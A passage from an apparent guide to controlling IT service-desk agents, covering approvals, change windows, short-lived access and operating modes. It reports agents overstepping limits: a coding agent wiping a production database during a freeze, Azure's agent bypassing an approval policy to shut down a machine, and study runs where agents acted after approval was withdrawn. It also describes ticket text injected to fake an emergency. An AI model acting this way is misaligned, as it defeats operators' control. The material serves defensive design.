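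Suppose the gateway and its log have a sensitivity score of 1.75 and the records have a score of 1.5. The distance between an action on a record and an action on the gateway is then 1.75 × 2⁻¹ = 0.875. Let θ be 0.5 and the budget 0.875, with no areas that must be kept separate. Each row of the table after the first changes one thing in the first row's arrangement.

| Arrangement | Arrows | Outcome |
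|---|---|---|
| As described | None | Passes |
| The repair agent can also read the gateway's status | Approval → repair | Fails, because the approval agent can open access for an agent it influences |
| The approval and repair agents can exchange messages | Both directions between them | Fails for the same reason, and because the repair agent can influence its own approver |
| The diagnosis and repair agents can exchange messages | Both directions between them | Passes if the company has permitted both arrows |

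The failure in the third row is that the repair agent could press for an approval, and removing the channel solves the problem. The second row looks like a false alarm, since checking that the gateway came back up is good practice.

The first row passes even though a false change request could mislead the approval agent. The model gives that route an influence of zero because both agents use the same record, and Parisel leaves this kind of influence to other controls. Replacing the approval agent with a person would remove the failures in the second and third rows, but only because the model leaves people out and so doesn't account for whether that person reads what they approve.

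### Finding dangerous combinations

Microsoft recommends aggregate-permission analysis, which examines all of an agent's permissions together. For the gateway agent, a reviewer would list every role its account holds, the permissions it can borrow from users and the agents it can call, then work out what the agent could do with all of them combined. Microsoft also advises separate roles for gathering evidence and making repairs, with extra approval for deletions, exports and privilege changes.

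A list of forbidden pairs is simpler. The company might prohibit any account from both creating and approving changes, or from both approving changes and editing the approvers' group. An auditor can check such a list quickly, but it misses dangers that require three permissions. Consider an agent that can read personnel files, copy text into tickets and add outsiders to a ticket's mailing list. If each pair of these permissions has a legitimate use, the company won't forbid any pair, and the agent can use all three to leak a personnel file.

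Spera's method handles larger sets. It starts with the permissions an agent or group holds, adds whatever they jointly make possible, and repeats until nothing new appears. If the result contains something forbidden, the original set is unsafe. The calculation is fast for any given set, but somebody must first write down the rules for how permissions combine. Steps that need several capabilities at once are common in ordinary work. Spera found at least one in 42.6% of 900 task records from public benchmarks.

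Companies can also limit which agents may call one another, as Parisel's list of permitted arrows does. The safest list would let the proposing agent reach the approver only through the change request. Monitoring every agent's working memory could reveal a harmful task split into harmless pieces, but *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) points out that agents may belong to different parties with their own safety mechanisms. If a supplier runs the gateway, the company probably can't read what the supplier's agent reads.

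Rules this cautious will flag many harmless arrangements, as the status check shows. Parisel replies that a warning calls for review and does not prove that anything went wrong. The analysis runs when permissions or workflows change, so a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't interrupt a repair. This defence is reasonable if false alarms are rare enough that reviewers keep reading the warnings, but Parisel has not measured how often they occur.

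Blocking actions as they happen disrupts legitimate work more directly. Jing's system refused 6 of 54 legitimate operations, or 11.1%. People can't carefully review every doubtful action either, so AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends pausing only for decisions where human judgement changes the outcome. No routine job needs permission to both create and approve changes, so a company can forbid an account from doing both with little disruption and reserve human review for combinations that have a legitimate use.

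## Limits on when the agent may act

Separate accounts stop the repair agent from approving its own patch, but it can still install an approved patch at 10 a.m. on a Monday. Four limits on timing are easy to confuse.

| Limit | Question | For the VPN patch |
|---|---|---|
| Start time | When may the work begin? | Between 22:00 and 22:30 |
| Permission lifetime | How long does the agent's access last? | 60 minutes from the start |
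| Approval validity | How long does the decision to patch hold? | For tonight only, and only while the gateway and the patch stay as they were |
| Delay of effect | How long can someone still undo the result? | Two days, while the gateway keeps its old version |

At 10:00, the agent may have a valid token and a valid approval for work it should not start until night. At 22:15, the window for that work may be open and the token valid, but the approval may be out of date because someone has since reconfigured the gateway it describes.

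### The latest safe start

Let the change window run from *a* to *b*. Let the work take *w* and its reversal, the rollback, take *r*. The agent may start at time *t* if

a ≤ t and t + w + r ≤ b

and if no blackout window overlaps any part of the period from t to t + w + r. The latest start is therefore b − (w + r), or earlier if a blackout intervenes. Suppose the VPN patch takes 40 minutes to install and 20 to undo, and the window runs from 22:00 to 23:30. The latest start is 60 minutes before 23:30, which is 22:30.

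An agent that started at 22:45 would finish at 23:25 if all went well. If the patch failed at the end, the rollback would run until 23:45, after the window had closed. The rule also requires the agent to start the rollback by 23:10 if the patch is still incomplete, regardless of when the work began.

The blackout condition covers the whole period because a job can start outside a blackout and run into one. If a payroll run puts the gateway in a blackout from 23:15, the latest start moves to 22:15.

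Some products contain simpler versions of this rule. Ivanti's *Deployment Template* describes a cut-off of up to 60 minutes before the window closes, after which the software starts no new patch installations. Reboots have a separate cut-off. AWS's *Maintenance window scheduling and active period options* gives an example of a five-hour window that accepts no new tasks in its last two hours. That cut-off is set for the window rather than for each job, so it has to leave enough time for the longest job.

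A company must also decide what happens to work still running at the cut-off. Under AWS's *cutoffBehavior*, the "cancel" setting lets a running automation continue and only prevents new ones from starting. If a task sends commands to a server, the system instead tries to stop the command. Stopping a patch halfway could do more harm than letting it finish late.

### Schedules that warn and schedules that block

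The start rule protects the gateway only if some software refuses a call that breaks the rule. ServiceNow's documented check for blackout and maintenance windows displays a warning and lists the conflicts on the change request. According to ServiceNow's *Conflict detection*, updated in March 2026, the check uses the planned start and end dates. It looks for clashes involving the affected item, its parents and children in the configuration database, and the person assigned to the work. An agent that files a request for 22:00 but acts at 10:00 would get no warning, because the planned time is acceptable. Some conflict settings are also off by default, according to ServiceNow's *Detect change conflicts*.

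ServiceNow's *IT Service Management AI agent collection schedule a change agentic workflow* also describes an agent that a person starts manually to find the earliest free slot for a change. If an affected item already has other work scheduled, the agent suggests another time within 90 days that fits the blackout and maintenance schedules. This agent helps people plan but doesn't stop another agent from acting before the scheduled time.

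The Brazil release, described in ServiceNow's *Change Management release notes* from September 2026, goes beyond warnings with a "change lockdown" that lets change managers pause some or all in-progress changes during a major event. The software puts any request that falls inside the lockdown on hold until someone reschedules it.

BMC's *Creating and managing change freeze schedules* describes two types of freeze. "Change prohibited" blocks changes during the period, while "Requires approval" allows them with additional approval. An administrator must enable the feature, which is available only in the product's web-app screens. A company should therefore test whether a freeze also applies to requests that an agent files through another interface.

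These controls act on the change request, so an agent with its own login to the gateway can still act without a valid one. ServiceNow may detect this, but only after the employees working from home have lost their connections. According to ServiceNow's *Disable the creation of an unauthorized change request*, the software checks whether an updated item belongs to an open request and, if not, creates a request and sends a notification.

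A time condition in an access policy can block an agent's calls outside a set period. AWS publishes a sample policy that allows an action only between two fixed dates. AWS checks the time at each call, so a call outside that period fails unless another policy allows it. This kind of policy needs new dates for every change window. Oracle's *Time-based access control for IAM policies* (2021) describes conditions that can be based on days of the week and hours of the day.

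A condition on the current time doesn't include the length of the job, so the company has to work out the latest start and give the rollback its own rule:

```
allow install_patch    on vpn-gw-1  from 22:00 to 22:30
allow roll_back_patch  on vpn-gw-1  from 22:00 to 23:30
```

Both rules need the correct time zone. The AWS sample uses UTC, so a rule written as 22:00 would take effect at 23:00 local time for a London office in summer.

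AWS can also connect its automation service to a calendar. Automations run at any time by default, but AWS's *Implement change controls for Automation* describes a setting that stops accounts from running them unless the calendar permits it. AWS's *Adding Change Calendar dependencies to Automation runbooks* shows how to put the same check inside a single automation, which then continues only if the calendar is open. A calendar can be open by default and closed during listed events, which suits blackouts, or closed by default and open during listed events, which suits change windows. A calendar that is closed by default is safer for an agent because a forgotten entry delays a patch instead of allowing one at the wrong time.

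A freeze stated only as an instruction is weaker than any of these controls. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) mentions a coding agent that wiped a production database during a code freeze. No published experiment appears to compare the same IT agents under warnings and under enforced windows. The case for enforcement is based on how the software works, not on measured reductions in outages.

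### Emergency exceptions

If attackers start exploiting the gateway's flaw on Monday morning, waiting until 22:00 would be more dangerous than disconnecting people. The University of Missouri System allows emergency changes at any hour if a member of its executive change board, a group of directors, approves. Staff must log the change, and the advisory board reviews it at its next meeting. If the change would normally count as major, staff must also notify the IT department before starting.

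The emergency route is much quicker than the two weeks' notice the university requires for a major change, so a team that has missed the deadline has a reason to describe ordinary work as urgent. The review takes place too late to prevent any outage the change causes. An agent adds another risk, because an outsider can write "production is down, patch now" in a ticket. If the agent repeats this in its summary, a director woken at three in the morning may approve a change for an emergency that doesn't exist.

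The agent should be able to request an emergency change, but not to decide whether it qualifies as an emergency or to grant the exception. The approver needs evidence from a source other than the ticket, such as the gateway's monitoring. The exception should apply to one action on one machine and expire within hours. It should lift only the timing rule, so that an agent installing an urgent patch does not also gain access to personnel files.

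The calendar needs the same protection, because an agent that can edit a blackout window can get around it without an exception. BMC restricts freeze schedules to people with particular change-management permissions. Freshservice, another ITSM product, lets only administrators and staff with a specific permission edit its windows. ServiceNow's *Change Management release notes* for the Australia release list a new option to exclude a change from conflict detection, which an agent should not be able to select.

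There appear to be no published figures on how often staff or agents misuse emergency routes. A company can count its own cases by comparing each emergency request with what the later review found.

### Access that ends with the task

Under just-in-time access, an agent gets permission only for a specific job, such as installing a patch, and the system automatically withdraws that permission afterward. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes. It also advises revoking elevated permissions when the operation completes or the session expires.

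A token can expire before the agent finishes its work. Suppose the agent starts patching the gateway at 22:30 with a 30-minute token, but the work takes 40 minutes. If the agent is sending commands one at a time, the gateway rejects the next command after 23:00 and is left partly patched. If the gateway is running the installation as a single job, the job can finish at 23:10, but the agent can't check the result or undo the installation.

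*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that when a token expires during a workflow, it can force a new authorisation without re-establishing the purpose of the old one. The server that renews the token should therefore check the change request and the change window again before extending the agent's access.

A 60-minute token would cover both the installation and the rollback, provided the server issues it when work begins. If the agent obtains it at 22:00 while reading the request and starts work at 22:30, the token expires at 23:00, 30 minutes into the work. A separate rollback permission is safer because the agent can still undo the patch after losing the right to install anything. If the rollback overruns, an engineer should take over with her own access.

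A token can also last longer than the job. If the agent starts at 22:00 with a 60-minute token and finishes at 22:40, it still has 20 minutes of access that it doesn't need. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a system that withdraws permission when a subtask ends. In its example, a coding agent gains access to a second file for one edit and loses it when the edit is done. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a permission passed to another agent can't outlast the original. If the gateway agent asks a second agent to test the patch, the second agent's access must end no later than the gateway agent's.

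Ending a permission doesn't necessarily stop work already under way. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) discusses calls that a system has permitted but not yet carried out when access closes. The system has to complete such a call before withdrawing access, or check it again immediately before it takes effect. Otherwise a restart that the agent queued at 23:29 could run after midnight.

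Expiry by the clock also gives less protection against a fast agent. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, expresses the exposure after revocation as

V = v × TTL

where v is the number of calls the agent makes per unit of time and TTL is the token's lifetime. At 100 calls a second, a 60-second token allows up to 6,000 calls after its owner has withdrawn permission. If the token instead expires after 50 uses, the maximum is 50 at any speed. Parakhin's simulation produced exactly these figures, which confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test a real agent. For the gateway, a single unwanted restart is already too many, so the patch permission should allow one installation and one rollback.

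*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that keep memory between sessions, found mechanisms to grant and check permissions but almost none to revoke them dynamically or let them expire. Published work therefore gives an IT department little evidence for choosing between a 15-minute access token and an hour-long one.

### Approvals that go stale

Suppose that on Tuesday the change board approves the patch for installation on Thursday night, because a second gateway can carry the traffic. That gateway fails on Thursday afternoon. The window still opens at 22:00 and the request is still marked as approved, but installing the patch would now disconnect everyone.

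An agent may check something and then act after it has changed, which security researchers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark and found that 56 required the agent to read something and later act on the assumption that it had not changed. Combining the check and the action in one tool, along with other defences, shortened the gap between them from 1.77 seconds to 0.08 and cut the share of runs with the flaw from 12% to 8%. The experiment used the older GPT-4o, and its gaps lasted seconds, while a change request can wait for days.

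*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested what agents do when an approval becomes invalid during a task. The agents' instructions permitted a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it held. After each agent's first preparation or write, the experimenter withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. Some agents got no signal, some got a notice, and some had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent completed the task without valid approval.

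| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's safety filter refused some runs. Notices worked well for the three stronger models. The status tool helped only when agents used it. GPT checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Sonnet did so in 12. The agents could not have detected some of the changes in the "no signal" runs, so those figures don't measure carelessness alone.

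The approval should therefore be rechecked whether or not the agent chooses to do so. When the service receiving the request checked the approval as it made the change, no unauthorised change went through. This follows from the design, so how much work the agents could still finish is more informative. Of the 42 runs in which the agent could have recovered properly, for instance by renewing a condition, GPT did so in 30 and Sonnet in 16.

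For the VPN patch, the final check should confirm that the approval is still active, the patch file is the one the board reviewed, the gateway still has the configuration the board approved, and the second gateway is working. All four conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose the board approves the patch for configuration 7, approves it again for configuration 8, and then withdraws the second approval. If the gateway is now in configuration 8, a check that looks separately for an active approval and for a record naming the current configuration could pass by combining the first approval with the withdrawn one. Santos-Grueiro's method rejects this combination because no active approval covers configuration 8.

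The check is harder when approvals are in ServiceNow and the patch runs on the gateway, because either system can change while the other is being checked. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a short-lived permission for one exact action. The approval system issues the reservation, and the target system uses it up as it makes the change. If the board withdraws its approval after the reservation is issued, the agent can still use it until it expires, so it should last no more than a few minutes.

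Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security notices for three agent products, describing cases where an approval did not properly cover what the agent did. In five of these cases, something had changed after the approval. One of the products, OpenClaw, ran a script that somebody had rewritten after a user approved it.

People don't need to approve everything twice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that frequent requests for reauthorisation cause fatigue and encourage broad "remember my approval" settings. Software can check the facts behind an approval and return the request to the board only if one has changed. There is still little research on this timing problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only two papers on it, and neither concerns IT change requests.

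### Rate and simultaneous work

An agent that starts at a valid time could still restart the gateway every five minutes until the window closes. A rate limit, such as one restart an hour, gives people time to notice that restarts aren't fixing the fault. An agent that reaches a rate limit keeps its permission and can continue later, whereas one that reaches Parakhin's limit on uses must obtain a new permission.

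The company also needs a limit on simultaneous work. If one agent restarts vpn-gw-1 while another patches vpn-gw-2, they could disconnect every remote employee even though each followed its own rules. The limit must therefore cover both gateways together, whichever agent is acting. RubyDoc.info's *Method* lists settings for maximum concurrency and maximum errors in AWS's maintenance tasks. If these allowed one gateway at a time and no errors, a failed patch on the first gateway would stop the task before it reached the second.

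GitLab's *Change Management* describes a broader limit, which blocks software deployments and some configuration changes while one of GitLab's most critical changes is in progress. GitLab's *Production Change Lock* describes a freeze that can stop automation from overwriting a manual rollback. The gateway needs the same protection if an engineer restores the old version while the agent is still trying to install the new one.

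### A delay built into the target system

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that customers would be able to restore storage volumes deleted through the API, Railway's interface for software, for 48 hours, as they already could for volumes deleted through the dashboard. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway support thread, an employee had told another customer, who lost a volume in April, that the 48 hours did not cover deletions through the API.

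The delay applies even if the agent has a valid token, an open change window and a current approval. A mistaken call can be reversed after it runs, but only if somebody notices within 48 hours. If an agent deletes a volume at 18:00 on Friday, the period ends at 18:00 on Sunday, before most office staff return. The service that uses the volume may stop working in the meantime, so the delay protects data better than availability.

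Delayed deletion can confuse whoever requested it. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes seeing a volume still listed, concluding that the deletion had failed, and repeating it. An agent could make the same error and then try a more powerful tool. The call should therefore return a pending status and the time when the deletion becomes final.

In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), Railway's support bot told a customer that nobody could shorten the delay before deletion. This is inconvenient for a company that needs to erase leaked personal data quickly, but the delay would not serve its purpose if the agent could override it.

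A restart disconnects people immediately, so the target system can't make it reversible in this way. For the VPN patch, the nearest equivalent is to keep the old software and configuration for a few days where the agent can't delete them.

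## Operating modes, from assistance to pre-approved action

An agent's operating mode is the setting that determines whether it only advises, acts after approval, or acts alone. Depending on the mode, an agent with the right tool, a valid token and an open change window may still have to wait for a person. Vendors name their modes differently, but most fit on a four-step scale.

| Mode | On the VPN ticket | What people decide |
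|---|---|---|
| Read and advise | The agent writes its diagnosis in the ticket, and an engineer restarts the service | Every action |
| Propose and wait | The agent prepares the restart and runs it once someone approves | Each action, before it runs |
| Act alone on a pre-approved list | The agent restarts the service at night because that restart is on the list | Each kind of action, once |
| Act alone within a broader goal | The agent has to keep remote access working, and chooses between a restart, new settings and moving users to the other gateway | The goal and its limits |

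Giving an agent a goal instead of a list of pre-approved actions is a larger step than it looks. Somebody has examined every kind of action on the list, but an agent working towards a goal can combine permitted actions in ways that nobody has examined.

One agent can operate in different modes for different tasks. The gateway agent might restart the VPN service on its own at night, wait for approval before installing a patch, and only advise on faults in the login server.

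### Whether the agent asks and whether it can

A mode decides whether the agent asks before acting, while a permission decides whether it can act at all. Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft product that diagnoses and repairs faults in systems on the company's Azure cloud, has a separate setting for each. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) In Review mode, the agent proposes a change and waits. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports afterwards. The March 2026 edition of Microsoft's *Run modes* shows how the two settings combine:

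| Action | Does the agent have permission? | Review mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Yes | Reads with its own permission | Reads with its own permission |
| Read-only | No | Asks for temporary access | Asks for temporary access |
| State-changing | Yes | Asks for consent, then uses its own permission | Acts with its own permission |
| State-changing | No | Asks for consent, then for temporary access | Asks for temporary access |

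The operating mode affects only changes. Even in Autonomous mode, an agent that lacks permission stops and asks. If the gateway fails at night and nobody is awake to grant access, the agent can diagnose the fault but not repair it.

If an agent in Review mode has broad permissions and reaches its target by a route that doesn't trigger the approval prompt, only those permissions limit the damage. Microsoft described such a case in August 2026. Its agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent recalled a similar case in which a shutdown had been safe. It then shut the machine down by a route that the approval policy didn't cover. No permission check stopped it, because it had valid authority for the action.

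Some of the product's prohibitions apply in every mode, whatever permissions the agent has. According to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, the agent never runs delete commands and can't modify a resource that an administrator has protected with a read-only lock.

### Requesting, approving and lending authority

Azure SRE Agent has four roles for the people who work with it. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* divides the relevant powers like this:

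| Role | Request an action | Approve an action | Write the agent's response plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | No | No | No |
| Standard User | Yes | No | No |
| Author | No | No | Yes |
| Administrator | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An engineer on the service desk would be a Standard User. She asks the agent to fix the gateway, the agent drafts the repair, an administrator approves it, and the agent carries it out. The server enforces these roles even where the web page lets her click the button. But an administrator can both request and approve, and whoever creates the agent automatically becomes an administrator. A company that wants full segregation of duties therefore needs at least two administrators and a rule that they can't approve their own requests.

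When the agent's account lacks permission, an administrator can let it use hers. The agent first tries the command with its own credentials. If Azure denies the command, a "Grant permissions" button appears in place of the usual "Approve action". When the administrator clicks it, the agent repeats the command with her credentials, and the result shows her name. If she lacks the permission too, the command fails again.

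Under Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, the agent borrows an administrator's permissions for one task, then returns to its own identity. During what Microsoft calls a deep investigation, however, the agent reuses the borrowed permissions for every operation in that task, so an administrator who clicks to allow one command may be allowing several. This arrangement is also looser than Thakker's rule for delegated authority, under which an agent can do only what both it and the person may do. The Azure agent borrows permissions to take actions that its own permissions don't allow.

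### Defaults and rules that override the mode

Microsoft has loosened the defaults. In March 2026, a new incident response plan (the instructions the agent follows for one class of incident) started in Review mode, and an agent-wide setting capped the mode of every plan. The June edition lists Autonomous as the default for new plans. The agent-wide setting is now a fallback for plans without their own mode, though it still limits the mode a Standard User can choose when creating a scheduled task through the product's API. Microsoft still recommends Review for production incidents, so customers should set each plan's mode themselves.

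In Review mode, the agent needs approval only for changes to Azure infrastructure, according to the October edition of Microsoft's *Run Modes*. It can send emails and post to Teams without approval unless the customer adds separate rules.

Microsoft's *Tool access policies* explains that those rules can override the mode in either direction. A tool with an "allow" rule runs immediately, even in Review mode. A tool with an "ask" rule pauses in Review mode, but in Autonomous mode the software approves the request automatically. Any user can add an allow rule for a single conversation, unless an administrator has denied the tool everywhere. According to the documentation, an engineer who isn't allowed to approve a restart can therefore remove the need for approval in her own conversation.

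An allow rule changes only whether the agent asks for approval. If the agent's account can read but not write, a restart still needs an administrator's authority. A company that cares who approves restarts should therefore rely on the account's permissions and treat the operating mode as an extra safeguard.

### Modes by tool and by request type

In ServiceNow, each tool has its own operating mode. According to *Add an MCP server tool to an AI agent*, a supervised tool needs input from a person while it runs, while an autonomous tool runs without it. ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent* suggests supervising sensitive or critical actions. The gateway agent could then search logs without approval but need a person's approval for every restart, whichever ticket led to it. The mode doesn't replace access lists, run-as identities or role masking, which ServiceNow configures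 separately.

Jira Service Management, Atlassian's ITSM product, sets the operating mode by type of request. Its agent, Request Resolver, drafts a plan for each ticket. In supervised mode, a team member can edit the plan before selecting "Start Plan", and the agent then works through the steps in order. In autonomous mode, the agent starts immediately. Atlassian's *Execution modes in Request Resolver* recommends autonomous mode for requests such as access to an application or a group, but the mode isn't available for onboarding new employees.

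In both Jira modes, the agent pauses at steps it has low confidence in, which usually include irreversible actions such as deleting files or sending external emails. The word "usually" is Atlassian's, so customers should test which steps cause a pause.

Approving a whole plan interrupts people less than approving each tool call, and it lets them see how the steps fit together. But a mode that applies to a whole request type does not limit privilege precisely. If the company lets the agent handle VPN tickets autonomously because most need only a password reset, the same mode applies to a ticket that needs a gateway restart. ServiceNow's setting handles that case better because the restart tool can stay supervised.

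### From standard change to pre-approval

A company can pre-approve an agent's action by making it a standard change. ServiceNow's *Standard change catalog* requires such changes to have a proven history of success, and staff can propose, modify and retire the templates for them. By default, a proposed template goes to members of the change management group for approval, according to ServiceNow's *Propose a standard change template*. ServiceNow's built-in standard changes include rebooting a Windows server, which is similar to restarting a VPN service.

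A template written for engineers isn't safe for an agent to use unchanged. It might call for restarting the VPN service if users report dropped connections. An experienced engineer would also check that the other gateway was up and that a colleague hadn't restarted the service ten minutes earlier, even if the template didn't mention these checks. For an agent, the template has to list them, and software has to enforce them. The agent's account should also have access only to the templates meant for it. If it can order anything in the catalogue, it has every pre-approval the company has given its engineers.

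For the gateway, the pre-approval might look like this, with the patch alongside for comparison:

| Part | VPN restart | VPN patch |
|---|---|---|
| Named action | Restart the service "vpn" | Install a file that is new each time |
| Named targets | vpn-gw-1 or vpn-gw-2, one at a time | The same gateways |
| Preconditions | Monitoring confirms the fault, the other gateway is working, and nobody has restarted this one in the past hour | Different for each patch, because each can break something different |
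| Window | 22:00 to 05:00, outside blackout windows | 22:00 to 23:30 |
| Rollback | None. If the service isn't back in five minutes, the agent stops and calls the engineer on duty | Restore the old version, which takes 20 minutes |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or at once if the gateway's software, the restart tool or the agent's model changes | After one installation |

The restart qualifies even though nobody can undo it. Its effect is brief and familiar, and the second gateway limits the harm.

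The patch stays under review because twenty successful patches show only that the installation procedure works, and patch 21 contains different code. It might install correctly and still lock out everyone with an older laptop. If the company tested each patch on a spare gateway first, it could eventually pre-approve the installation step, but somebody would still have to approve each patch file.

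### Capability and allowed autonomy

An agent may be able to install the patch perfectly well and still have to wait. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, build a framework on this distinction. They work at ExxonMobil, and they published it in July 2026. It rates what a system can do from C1 to C5 and what the organisation allows it to do from A1 to A5:

| Level | Human role | What the agent may do |
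|---|---|---|
| A1 | Hands on | Carry out one limited task when a person calls it |
| A2 | Instructions on | Recommend, while people carry out every action |
| A3 | Eyes on | Carry out multi-step tasks under supervision. Each action needs approval, a way to reverse it, or a safeguard that limits the harm |
| A4 | Mind on | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval of individual steps, even irreversible ones |
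| A5 | Mind off | Run an operation within set policies, without routine human intervention |

Reviewers first rate the system's capability, which caps its level, so a C4 system can get A4 at most. They then judge whether the risk at a given level is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether people can reverse the actions, and who would be accountable. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower level. A system that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

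ExxonMobil applied this to two of its systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out a whole repair (C4), but it runs at A3 because a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It has capability C3 but only gives advice (A2), because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record and wrongly sized equipment is hard to replace once it is down a well. Zheng and colleagues give no failure rates for either system, so these examples illustrate the reasoning but don't show that it prevents harm.

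The levels are coarser than the modes a service desk needs. A3 includes both actions that must wait for approval and reversible actions that run without it, though at night only the first kind requires waking an engineer. The framework also mostly rates whole systems, whereas the gateway agent needs a different level for the restart than for the patch.

### What human approval catches

A human reviewer can stop a bad action and may know things that aren't in any log, such as that the chief executive is about to address all staff over the VPN. How often reviewers stop bad actions depends heavily on what information they see and how many requests they get.

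*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 requests from a simulated agent, half of them unsafe. One group saw a conventional prompt that briefly described the next action, and approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Another group saw the user's original restriction, the exact action and a statement of what it would do in combination with earlier steps, and approved 24%. The second group also approved fewer legitimate requests (86%, compared with 92%) and took longer to decide (a median of 33 seconds, compared with 16).

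Most of the improvement came from the extra information rather than its arrangement. Reviewers who got the same facts as a plain log in time order approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests, and the difference between that and 24% could be due to chance. The gateway request should therefore include the restart command and also tell the administrator that vpn-gw-2 is down and that the restart will disconnect everyone.

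Anthropic's figures are much worse. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used Anthropic's coding agent, and at one point the researchers replaced a routine permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting that check as a replacement for prompts, and the testers had no project of their own to lose. Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

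The difference between the studies is probably due largely to how rare the dangerous requests were. Half of the requests in Hossain's study were unsafe, so reviewers had reason to stay alert, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. A service desk is more like Anthropic's test. If a good agent makes one bad proposal in a hundred, its reviewers get little practice at refusing.

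People who tire of prompts may also switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of agents and file systems, found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear.

Human approval may be a better check if agents ask for it less often and about larger decisions. Users of Anthropic's agent approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. This may only be because plans contain more to object to, but a reviewer who sees a whole repair can judge whether it makes sense.

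Written rules don't help much if they leave the decision to the same person. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions that averaged about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond its assigned task. Participants who approved every action individually blocked about 60% of these, while those who set rules in advance blocked about 40%. This second group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and, when prompted, approved 133 of 199 excessive actions. IT staff may be more careful with a gateway than these participants were with travel insurance, but a company that wants pre-approval to reduce prompts has to decide in advance what the agent may and may not do.

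Many organisations seem to be reducing human review already. JumpCloud's *AI Agents Are Entering Critical Workflows*, published in July 2026, reports a survey of 800 IT leaders in the US and UK. In six months, the share of organisations requiring human review before high-risk AI actions fell from 40% to 25%, while the share allowing full autonomy without human review rose from 11% to 26%. The most common arrangement, at 44%, was automated review after the event. JumpCloud sells software that manages agents' identities.

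JumpCloud calls the trends only directional, because the questions and the sample changed between the two surveys. The latest respondents all worked at companies with 200 to 2,500 employees that mainly use Google Workspace. In an earlier JumpCloud study, 24% of organisations let agents take high-risk actions without supervision, which is hard to reconcile with a starting point of 11% unless the questions differed. JumpCloud's press release, *New Study* (2026), announced in its headline that most organisations had abandoned human oversight, but by the company's own figures 60% already did not require review six months earlier.

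### How long a record justifies promotion

Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switch the patterns they consistently approve to Autonomous. Atlassian's *Get started with Request Resolver* recommends starting with supervised mode and making a request type autonomous once the team is confident in the results. Both are right to extend autonomy to one kind of work at a time. But consistent approval is weak evidence for granting autonomy, which should depend on what happened after each approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

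Even a perfect record proves less than it seems to. If an action fails with probability p each time, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 runs, this gives 2.95%. An action that fails 3% of the time would get through 100 runs without a failure about 1 time in 20. For large n, 3 divided by n approximates the result.

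| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If the gateway needs one restart a week, four weeks without a failure leave an upper bound of 53% on the failure rate, and reaching 1% would take almost six years. A service desk that resets 1,000 passwords a month could reach 1% in about nine days. Each action type therefore needs its own record. If the agent has completed 95 ticket updates and five restarts without failure, the bound for restarts is 45%, although pooling all 100 tasks would give 3%.

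The formula holds only if future runs resemble past ones and one failure doesn't make another more likely. A hundred restarts during a quiet month are weak evidence about a restart during a network outage. The company also has to count the proposals that reviewers rejected, because nobody will reject such proposals once the agent acts alone. If reviewers approved 100 restarts that all went well but refused five that would have caused an outage, the agent's record is five failures in 105.

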